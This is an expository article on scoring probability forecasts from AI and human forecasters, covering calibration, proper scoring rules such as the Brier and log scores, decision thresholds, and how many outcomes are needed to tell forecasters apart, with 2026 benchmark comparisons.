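# Scoring AI forecasters in deployment when only outcomes can be observed

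## Why one outcome cannot show whether a probability was right

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, usually as a percentage, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a 4% chance that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, or a 12% chance that a borrower will default. Weather services, hospitals and banks have long used computer models to produce these forecasts. More recently, chatbots and specialised products built on the same technology have begun to give probabilities for elections, wars and interest-rate decisions to anyone who asks. A system is deployed when it is in real use and people act on its forecasts. Those people have good reason to ask how reliable the forecasts are.

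A forecast can be any probability from 0 to 100%, but the event either happens or it doesn't. If the forecast is 70%, we can observe whether the event happened, but not whether its probability was 70%.

### A dry day after a 70% forecast

If a weather app gives a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday and Tuesday stays dry, the forecast may still have been exactly right. Suppose it rains on 70% of all days whose morning readings look like Tuesday's. Then 70% was the best forecast anyone could have made from those readings, even though Tuesday was one of the 30% that stay dry.

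The forecast may also have been poor. Perhaps the app was using old satellite pictures, the front had already turned north, and rain falls on only 20 in a hundred days like that. Or the figure may have been too low. If rain falls on 95 in a hundred such days, the user who left the umbrella at home was lucky to stay dry, and one dry day doesn't show how bad the advice was. A rival app that displays 10% every morning of the year, without using any weather data, looks the most accurate on Tuesday.

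Here, "true probability" means how often it rains on days that look alike given the available information. Someone with perfect knowledge of the atmosphere might put Tuesday's chance of rain at 0. The forecaster doesn't have that knowledge, and nobody can rerun Tuesday a hundred times to count how often it rains.

One outcome does give a little information. Suppose a user thinks the true chance of rain is equally likely to be 70% or 20%. A dry day has probability 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so after a dry day the user should give the second case a probability of 0.8 / (0.3 + 0.8), or about 73%. That is a modest shift from 50%, given how far apart the two candidates are. If the candidates were 70% and 60%, a dry day would raise the probability of the second only from 50% to 57%. A single outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

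Alexander (2026) recounts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize) within the year. AI then solved one. This outcome alone does not show that the forecasters were wrong, since one in twenty of the events that a faultless forecaster puts at 5% will happen. Alexander counts the forecast as a failure because it fits a pattern of underestimating AI progress year after year, but also reports that some experts see no problem.

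### Forecaster, user and scorer

Three parties take part in all this, and they see different things at different times.

The forecaster is the person or system that states the probability. On Monday evening, the app has pressure readings, radar and past weather to work from. A human forecaster will see Tuesday's weather, but a deployed model may never receive the outcome unless somebody sends it.

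The user receives the probability but seldom the readings behind it, and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella or move a garden wedding indoors before the outcome is known. By Tuesday night the user knows whether it rained on the garden. The user also knows the consequences of the decision, which the other two usually don't.

To compare stated probabilities with what happened, the scorer needs a copy of each forecast from before the event and a rule for settling the question, such as whether the airport gauge collected at least 0.2 millimetres of rain by midnight. Resolution is the act of settling the question and the moment it happens. The scorer records the outcome as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Under the airport rule, a shower that fell on the wedding but missed the airport is a 0. The scorer may collect thousands of pairs of forecasts and outcomes, far more than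 any one user sees, but none of them includes the true probability.

One party can have two roles. The company that runs the app often also keeps its forecasting record, and a user who deletes the app because of one outcome is also scoring it.

### What ten forecasts can show

With several forecasts on record, the scorer can begin to look for patterns. For example, three apps might each forecast the chance of rain for ten days, with rain falling on four of the first five days and one of the last five.

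| App | Forecast for each of days 1–5 (four wet) | Forecast for each of days 6–10 (one wet) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 99% | 1% |

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. App A is calibrated because it gave 50% ten times and rain fell on five of those days. App B is also calibrated because rain fell on four in five of its 80% days and one in five of its 20% days.

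App A still doesn't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A common way to measure discrimination is to pair every wet day with every dry day and find the fraction of pairs in which the wet day had the higher forecast, counting a tie as half. App A's forecasts tie in every pair, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. App B's forecasts form 25 pairs. The wet day had the higher forecast in 16 of them, the two tied in eight, and the dry day was higher in one, so app B scores 20 out of 25, or 0.8. Medical researchers call this measure the area under the curve.

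App C ranks the days exactly as app B does, so its discrimination is also 0.8. But app C is overconfident, meaning its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the frequencies justify. For example, it rains on one in five of the days when app C gives a 1% chance of rain.

These figures come out neatly because they are invented. Even if 80% is the right probability of rain for each of five days, the chance that exactly four of them turn out wet is only about 41%, and telling a good forecaster from a bad one takes far more than ten outcomes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of a much larger record, about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms that pool many people's forecasts. The pooled forecasts generally matched the observed event rates, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic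 bias. A forecaster that is well calibrated overall can therefore still be poorly calibrated on the questions a particular user cares about.

### Language models and rewards

Many of the newer forecasters are language models. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. It draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until it has a whole answer. When such a model answers a question about rain with "70%", the figure is generated text, and it need not equal any probability the model computed.

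In reinforcement learning, a further stage of training, the model produces an answer, a person or program gives it a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward might be a user's thumbs-up, or it might come from a formula that compares the stated probability with the outcome. If developers train a weather model on outcomes and it forecasts a 70% chance of rain for a Tuesday that stays dry, training pushes its forecasts for similar days lower, even if 70% was right. Wet days push them higher, and with a suitable formula these effects balance on average when the model gives the right probability.

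### How good AI forecasters are at the end of 2026

AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a select group of people with demonstrated forecasting skill. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where many people bet or vote on events.

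In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, so lower is better. The trend at the time pointed to parity in late 2026, but by July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* already listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's leading system was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent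 material and filters it, then has several language models make forecasts and another weigh their reasoning to produce a final forecast.

ForecastBench now reports accuracy on an index where a forecaster scores 100 by being certain and correct every time, and 50 by answering 50% to every question. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Harford correctly remarks that ordinary people and untuned models are much closer to guesswork than to perfection, but no forecaster can expect to score 100 when events are uncertain. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), before adjustments for difficulty, so an app that gave 70% on days when 70% was exactly right would score about 54. A score means little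 without knowing how hard the questions were, which is why *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) holds that forecasters can only be compared with each other.

ForecastBench compares superforecasters, who last took part in 2024, with AI systems that are answering newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. It also raises the possibility that AI systems copied market prices. On market questions the entrants could see the market price, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, tracked those prices almost perfectly. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (Dominus,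 2026), found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price ForecastBench had shown them, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. This somewhat weakens the case that AI systems have matched superforecasters, but the superforecasters also had the prices, and their lead over the market was not statistically significant after the correction either.

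FutureEval, a tournament series on the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids the stale comparison by having ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus pools each side into a team. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to what happened. A score of zero is a draw. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which corresponds to giving about 41% to what happened where the professionals gave 50%. The average was −1.25 by spring 2026, the season Wilson (2026) analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. In the summer it was −0.26, or 49.9% against 50%, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

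Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant, so the professionals' lead may be luck. Good Judgment wrote in its July reply that Metaculus's professionals led by a large margin, but the spring analysis did not appear until September. In the summer result, four of the ten professionals, ranked individually, still beat every bot. That comparison matters because a user normally consults one product, not a pool of the ten best.

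Comparisons between AI and human forecasters have changed minds among forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judges language models close to the best people on social and political questions, a year after writing that they could not compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, but the evidence is public. In August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to bots and people.

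### One question, one outcome

Until recently, the buyers of forecasts of this quality were institutions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that a forecast from a human team costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks. For that essay, Alexander asked a product from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.

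The agreement is mildly reassuring, though all three could share a mistake. The single outcome that would test them is fourteen years away. If infections have not halved by then, 1%, 7% and 30% will all look reasonable.

A weather service can check how often it rained on the thousands of days when it forecast a 70% chance of rain. Someone who pays $8 for one answer has no such record, and must judge the 7% forecast by how the system did on other people's questions, as scored by somebody else. Those questions may also differ in kind from the buyer's. People making decisions often want to know how likely one thing is if another happens first. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these conditional questions, about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

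## How proper scoring rules reward an honest probability

A scoring rule is a formula, chosen by the scorer, that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. If an app estimates a 70% chance of rain, it scores best on average by reporting 70% under some rules, but would score better by reporting 100% under others.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports probability p. Its expected score is q times its score if the event happens, plus 1 − q times its score if the event doesn't happen. A scoring rule is proper if reporting p = q always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The same algebra works if q is the frequency of rain on days that look alike, so a developer can also use it to find which probability will score best in the long run.

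Proper scoring rules came from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy, who gave the first clear statement of properness in 1956.

### The Brier score and the log score

On a single question the Brier score is (p − y)², where y is the outcome, 1 or 0. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, so older papers report figures twice as large.) A forecaster with belief q who reports p expects to score

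q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) comes from the event's uncertainty and does not depend on the report p. The term (p − q)² is the squared distance between report and belief. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If an app's belief is 70% and it reports 70%, its expected score is 0.21. If it reports 90%, its expected score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25.

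The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and higher is better. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p) / (p(1 − p)),

which is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it. The expected score therefore climbs until p = q and falls afterwards, and the log score is strictly proper too. The amount lost by reporting p instead of q is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a quantity known in information theory as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

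Developers already use the log score on a large scale when they train language models to predict text. The cross-entropy loss used in this training is the negative of the log score, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. This loss doesn't score a probability that the model states in an answer, such as "70%", so stated probabilities must be scored separately.

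Both proofs assume that the forecaster cares only about the expected score and that its forecast has no effect on the event.

### Accuracy and absolute error

The most familiar way to grade a yes-or-no forecast is to count it as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. An app whose estimate is 70% has an expected accuracy of 70% whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%. Accuracy is proper, because no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, because some dishonest reports score equally well. A forecaster graded on accuracy has no incentive to work out whether the chance is 55% or 95%.

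Absolute error, the distance between the forecast p and the outcome y, isn't proper, although it resembles the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects an error of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For a belief of 70%, this equals 0.7 − 0.4p, which keeps falling until p = 1. The forecaster therefore expects an error of 0.42 from honestly reporting 70%, but only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

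| Report, when the belief is 70% | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) | Expected accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | −0.632 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.34 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 | 70% |

*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that, among scores that raise the error to a power, only the square is proper. With the cube, for example, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting about 60%, and with the power 1.5 the best report is about 84%. This also explains why the ForecastBench index takes the square root after averaging the Brier scores. Taking the root question by question would turn each Brier score into an absolute error, and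 entrants could gain by reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe.

Improper and barely proper measures are still common. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers at the two conferences outside health care used accuracy, and few papers at any of the three used the Brier score or log score. Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer that kills the patient would count the same as an unnecessary treatment that leaves the patient impotent.

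### Where proper rules come from

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and nearly all of them can be described by a curve G(q), the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q, where higher scores are better. For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q), which falls from 0 at q = 0 to −0.25 at q = 0.5, then rises back to 0 at q = 1.

If the report stays at 90% while the belief q varies, the expected score is a weighted average of two possible scores, −0.01 if it rains and −0.81 if it doesn't. This average is −0.81 + 0.8q, so its graph is a straight line. The line touches the curve at q = 0.9, where the report is honest, and lies below it everywhere else. At q = 0.7, the curve is at −0.21 and the line is at −0.25, the same gap of 0.04 as before.

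Every possible report has a line like this. A rule is proper when each line touches the curve at its own report and never rises above it, and a curve that lies on or above all its tangent lines is, by definition, convex. The argument also runs backwards: draw any convex curve, take its tangent at p, and read off the two scores at the line's ends:

score if the event happens = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

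score if it does not = G(p) − pG′(p)

Here G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. Apart from some technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex curve, and strictly proper exactly when that curve also has no straight stretches. McCarthy and later the statistician Leonard Savage found this result for events with finitely many outcomes, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proved it for outcomes of any kind.

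A scoring rule is like a menu. Each item is labelled with a probability of rain and offers two scores, one if it rains and one if it doesn't. Under a strictly proper rule, the item labelled 70% has the highest expected score for someone who believes 70% and for no one else. Accuracy isn't strictly proper, because the items labelled 51% to 100% all offer the same two scores. If q is the forecaster's probability of rain, the best expected accuracy is the larger of q and 1 − q. Its graph is a V, and those items all share the line along the right arm.

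The spherical score comes from another curve, G(q) = √(q² + (1 − q)²). It divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The score is called spherical because this division scales the pair (p, 1 − p) to a vector of length one. The expected score is largest when that vector points the same way as the belief. With a belief of 70%, the expected score is 0.762 for an honest report and 0.729 for a report of 90%.

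### What a score has to do with decisions

With so many proper rules available, a scorer needs a reason to prefer one. The best reason comes from what users do with forecasts.

The couple deciding whether to move a garden wedding indoors loses c by moving it needlessly and 1 − c by leaving it out in the rain, on a scale where the two losses sum to 1. If q is the probability of rain, moving is worthwhile when q(1 − c) exceeds (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q > c, so c is the couple's threshold. If rain would be nineteen times as bad as a needless move, they should move the wedding whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. Someone deciding whether to cancel a holiday might have a threshold of 80%.

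If the chance of rain is q = 70% and an app forecasts p = 90%, most users lose nothing because they would make the same decision either way. The exaggeration misleads only people whose threshold for acting, c, is between 70% and 90%. They act when they should not, and each has an expected extra loss of c − q. Adding up these losses over all thresholds from q to p gives (p − q)²/2. The Brier score's expected penalty for misreporting is exactly twice this, so it is proportional to the total harm to a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

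Buja and colleagues, building on a theorem of Mark Schervish and others, describe every proper rule as a sum of decision costs with some weight on each threshold. The weight at threshold c is the curvature of G at c. For the log score, this is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1%, so the log score counts a bad decision at the 1% threshold about 25 times as heavily as one at 50%. The spherical score instead puts almost three times as much weight on the 50% threshold as on thresholds near 0% or 100%.

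Buja and colleagues also introduced the beta family, which lets a scorer choose the weights with two numbers, α and β. The weight at threshold c is proportional to c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1).

| Rule | α, β | Thresholds with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0, 0 | Close to 0 and 100% |
| Brier score | 1, 1 | All equal |
| Beta(2,8) | 2, 8 | Low ones, with a peak at 12.5% and an average of 20% |
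| Beta(8,8) | 8, 8 | Around 50% |
| Accuracy at a 50% cutoff | Both growing without limit, and equal | Only 50% |

A hospital that orders a biopsy at about a 20% chance of cancer might therefore score its model with Beta(2,8). In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five of the rules described here as training rewards for one language model. The resulting forecasters behaved differently, even though an honest report is optimal under all five rules.

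Medical statisticians have objected that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. Nobody waits for a 90% chance of cancer before ordering a biopsy, yet errors around 90% count as much as errors around 10%. Flores and colleagues accept this and offer versions of the Brier and log scores that average only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. These versions are not strictly proper. They give forecasts of 40% and 90% the same score, because every user with a threshold in the range would act on both. That seems acceptable for a tool that informs only one kind of decision. It is less acceptable for a chatbot, because its developer doesn't know whether the person asking about rain is planning a wedding or a walk, so the Brier score's equal weighting of all thresholds is a sensible default there.

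### Taking a Brier score apart

An average Brier score mixes the quality of the forecasts with the difficulty of the questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and find how often the event happened in each group. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. It gives a forecaster credit for sorting days into groups with different observed frequencies. The area under the curve is a different measure of the same ability. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency, or base rate. It depends only on the events, so it is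 the same for all forecasters who answer the same questions.

Of the three weather apps in the previous section, app A always forecast a 50% chance of rain, app B forecast 80% for the five mostly wet days and 20% for the five mostly dry ones, and app C forecast 99% and 1% for the same two groups.

| App | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
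| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.0361 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1961 | 0.22 |

Apps B and C sort the days into the same two groups, with rain on 80% and 20% of days, so both get 0.3² = 0.09 for discrimination. App C loses 0.19² = 0.0361 because its stated probabilities are 19 points too extreme. Anyone who noticed this pattern could remove that loss by reading app C's 99% as 80% and its 1% as 20%, which would give them app B's forecasts. Relabelling app A's forecasts can't help, because they are all the same.

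The last column compares each app with a reference forecaster that gives the base rate every day. The Brier skill score is 1 − (Brier score / reference Brier score). Perfect forecasts score 1, the base-rate forecast scores 0, and anything worse than the base rate is negative. Baranovski (2026) shows in *One Curve, Different Weights* that a calibrated forecaster's skill score equals its average forecast on days when the event happened minus its average on days when it didn't. App B's forecasts average 68% on wet days and 32% on dry days, a difference of 0.36.

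In a desert town where it rains one day in ten, an app with no skill that forecasts 10% every morning gets a Brier score of 0.09, much better than app B's 0.16. Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise comparing raw scores only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. Skill scores help when the situations differ, but they don't remove every difference in difficulty, because rain can be much harder to predict in one town than in another with the same base rate.

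A skill score is generally not proper, even when the underlying rule is, because the outcomes also affect the reference score in the denominator. Suppose a service calculated a skill score for each day and averaged them, using a fixed base rate of 30% as the reference forecast. The reference forecast's error is 0.09 on a dry day and 0.49 on a wet one, so dividing by it makes the app's mistakes count more than five times as heavily on dry days. An app whose estimate was 70% would then do best by reporting 30%. The usual practice of averaging first and dividing once is much safer. Murphy showed that the gain from shading reports then becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

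### How hard to punish a confident miss

The Brier and log scores agree that honesty is best, but they differ greatly on the cost of being confidently wrong.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | −∞ |

When an event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0.01% only slightly more than a forecast of 1%. The log score, using natural logarithms, falls by another 2.3 each time the forecast probability is divided by ten.

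This changes the order of the three apps. Their average log scores are −0.50 for app B, −0.69 for app A and −0.93 for app C. Overconfident app C does worse on the log score than an app that says 50% every day, but comfortably better on the Brier score. More data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many outcomes (Waghmare and Ziegel).

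Users with different thresholds would also disagree about which of these apps is better. Someone who acts at 50% makes two mistakes in ten days with app C and five with app A. For the couple with a 5% threshold, app A is better. They move the wedding every time, which means a small loss on each dry day. App C gives a 1% chance of rain on days when the chance is really 20%, so they don't move the wedding on those days and get soaked one day in ten. This makes their total loss four times as large as with app A. App C is better for thresholds between 20% and 80%, and app A is better for those between 1% and 20% or between 80% and 99%. The Brier score weights all these users equally, while the log score gives most of the weight to people like the couple.

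The case for the log score is strongest when rare events matter. Forecasting a 0.1% chance of a disaster whose true chance is 1% understates the danger tenfold. The expected Brier penalty is only 0.009², the same as for forecasting 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. The log score penalizes the same understatement about as much as forecasting 58% when the true chance is 50%, which seems much closer to how an insurer or a hospital would judge the error.

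On questions with several possible answers, the log score is essentially the only smooth proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. If a forecaster gave the winner of an election 40%, its log score is ln 0.4 however it divided the other 60% among the losers. The Brier score, summed over the candidates, is worse if all 60% went to one loser than if five losers shared it. Some statisticians think a fair rule must ignore the probabilities given to the other outcomes, but meteorologists have often wanted a rule that gives credit for near misses.

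A drawback of the log score is that it has no floor. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0 and it happens, the forecaster's average score becomes minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts can raise it. The same happens if the forecaster was right but the scorer recorded the wrong outcome. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one question to 1. Buja and colleagues also warn that fitting a simple model with the log score, which pushes it to be accurate at both extremes of probability, may leave it poor at both.

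Scorers who want most of the log score's severity often limit how extreme the forecasts can be. Turtel and colleagues raised probabilities below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered those above 99.9% to 99.9%, so the worst possible log score was about −6.9. They acknowledge that this punishes extreme overconfidence less than the full rule would. A forecaster also gains nothing by distinguishing a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million. This matters little for everyday questions, but it removes the main reason to use the log score for catastrophic risks.

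### Temperatures, losses and other quantities

Many forecasts concern an amount, such as tomorrow's temperature or a bank's losses on its loans. The full forecast is then a distribution, which says how likely each value is. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to this case. For any temperature x, the distribution implies a yes-or-no forecast of whether the day will be at or below x. The CRPS takes the Brier score of that forecast and adds it up over every possible x:

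CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the stated probability that the value is at or below x, y is the value that occurred, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an app gives a 50% chance of 18 degrees and a 50% chance of 22, and the temperature turns out to be 20. Below 18 and above 22, the implied forecasts are certain and correct, so they add nothing to the score. At each temperature between 18 and 22, the implied forecast is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Over four degrees, that adds up to a CRPS of 1 degree. Probability forecasts are easy to compare with ordinary ones because the CRPS is in the units of the outcome and, for a forecast of a single certain value, equals the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A certain forecast of 22 would have scored 2 degrees.

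The CRPS is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite mean, and it gives credit for near misses. In this example, the log score would give the app minus infinity because the app put no probability on exactly 20. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the CRPS is the most popular rule in meteorology for quantities of this kind.

A common shortcut is to ask for a single best guess and score it by squared error. The expected squared error of a guess g is the variance of the outcome plus (g − mean)², which is the Brier identity with the mean in place of q. The best guess is therefore the mean, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. This is harmless for a yes-or-no event, coded as 1 or 0, because the mean is the probability q, which determines the whole distribution. For a numerical quantity, the mean can leave out almost everything about the distribution, including its spread.

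Imagine a loan with a 90% chance of no loss and a 10% chance of losing $10,000. The mean loss is $1,000. A model that understands the loan perfectly guesses $1,000, and so does one that is certain of losing exactly $1,000, which can't even happen. Their squared errors are identical every time. The CRPS separates them: the expected score is $900 for the correct distribution and $1,800 for the false certainty. (Absolute error would reward a guess of zero, because it favours the median, the value that the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. That is also why it drives yes-or-no forecasts to 0 or 100%.)

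Even the CRPS can miss errors in forecasts of the largest losses, which are often what a bank most needs to know about. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for a wide class of proper rules, there is always a false distribution whose expected score is as close as one likes to that of the true one, although the two differ in how fast extreme values become rare. Several versions of the CRPS give large losses more weight, but a model that badly understates the chance of a once-in-a-century loss can still score almost as well on average as one that gets it right.

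## How many outcomes it takes to tell a good forecaster from a bad one

A proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best score on average. A worse forecast may still score better on a single outcome, and it often will over a few dozen. The number of outcomes a scorer needs to tell two forecasters apart depends on how much their forecasts differ, how rare the events are and how strongly the outcomes are correlated.

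### A forecast of 70% against one of 80%

Take a series of independent events, each with a true chance of 0.7. Forecaster A gives 0.7 every time and forecaster B gives 0.8.

| | Chance | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | B's score minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.64 | +0.15 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.22 | +0.01 |

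B scores better on 70% of occasions but loses by three times as much on the other 30%, so its average score is worse by 0.01. Something similar happened in the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament between bots and professional forecasters. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the two teams finished almost level.

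The difference in score is either −0.05 or +0.15 for each outcome, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. That is nine times the average difference the scorer is trying to detect. B leads whenever the event has happened more than 75% of the time so far. The chance that B leads is 70% after one outcome, 38% after ten, 11% after a hundred and 0.2% after 660.

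Being ahead is weak evidence, so statisticians usually ask for more. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when two forecasters are equally good, and a test with 80% power detects a real difference of a given size 80% of the time. Meeting both standards takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 660

independent outcomes. An average strays more than 1.96 of its own standard deviations from its expected value 5% of the time, and the 0.84 supplies the margin for 80% power. With the log score the answer is about 600, so the choice of rule makes little difference here.

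More generally, if A gives the true probability q and B gives b, telling them apart by Brier score takes about 31.4 × q(1 − q) / (b − q)² outcomes. When q is 70%, 165 outcomes are enough if B gives 90%, but it takes more than 2,600 if B gives 75%, because each halving of B's error quadruples the number.

Comparing A and B takes so many outcomes because they would score equally well if the true chance were 75%, midway between their forecasts. The scorer therefore has to distinguish a frequency of 70% from one of 75%. Checking B alone is easier, since about 140 outcomes are enough to show that events B puts at 80% don't happen 80% of the time.

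### Rare and correlated events

Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1%, and A forecasts 1% while B forecasts 0.1%. Showing that A is better takes about 3,800 forecasts with the Brier score and 2,100 with the log score. These figures are rough because they rest on only about 38 and 21 disasters, but few organisations will ever see that many of the disasters they worry about most. Checking B alone again takes fewer forecasts. In 500 forecasts, the probability of three or more disasters is 1.4% if B is right and 88% if the true chance is 1%.

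Correlation between outcomes also raises the number needed. An app that forecasts rain for ten suburbs on 66 days collects 660 outcomes, but if the suburbs always have the same weather, only 66 of them are independent. If the score differences within each group of m outcomes have correlation ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten suburbs with a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the scorer needs about 3,600 outcomes instead of about 660.

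The problem is worse when every question is correlated with every other. If each pair has correlation ρ, n questions provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand questions are equivalent to fewer than twenty independent ones. A thousand questions about AI that all resolve in the same year could easily be correlated this way, because one unexpected breakthrough would affect many of the answers.

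### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

The figure of 660 applies when A and B forecast the same events, so that the scorer can subtract one score from the other on each event. If they forecast different events, luck affects each score separately, and the scorer needs about 8,600 outcomes for each forecaster, even when all the events are equally hard to predict. ForecastBench compares superforecasters from 2024 with AI systems answering newer questions, so it mostly cannot subtract scores event by event.

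The simplest test divides the average of the paired differences by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where n is the number of differences. The bootstrap replaces this formula with simulation. A computer draws n of the observed differences at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and records their average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true average difference. If questions come in related groups, the computer should draw whole groups. The Forecasting Research Institute used a bootstrap to compare Cassi's system with the superforecasters.

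The Diebold–Mariano test, which economists introduced in 1995, handles differences that are correlated over time. In place of the ordinary variance it uses

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3 and more distant days have none, V is 1.6 times the ordinary variance, and the 660 outcomes become about 1,060. The test assumes that the differences behave in the same way throughout the record. That is doubtful for a product whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

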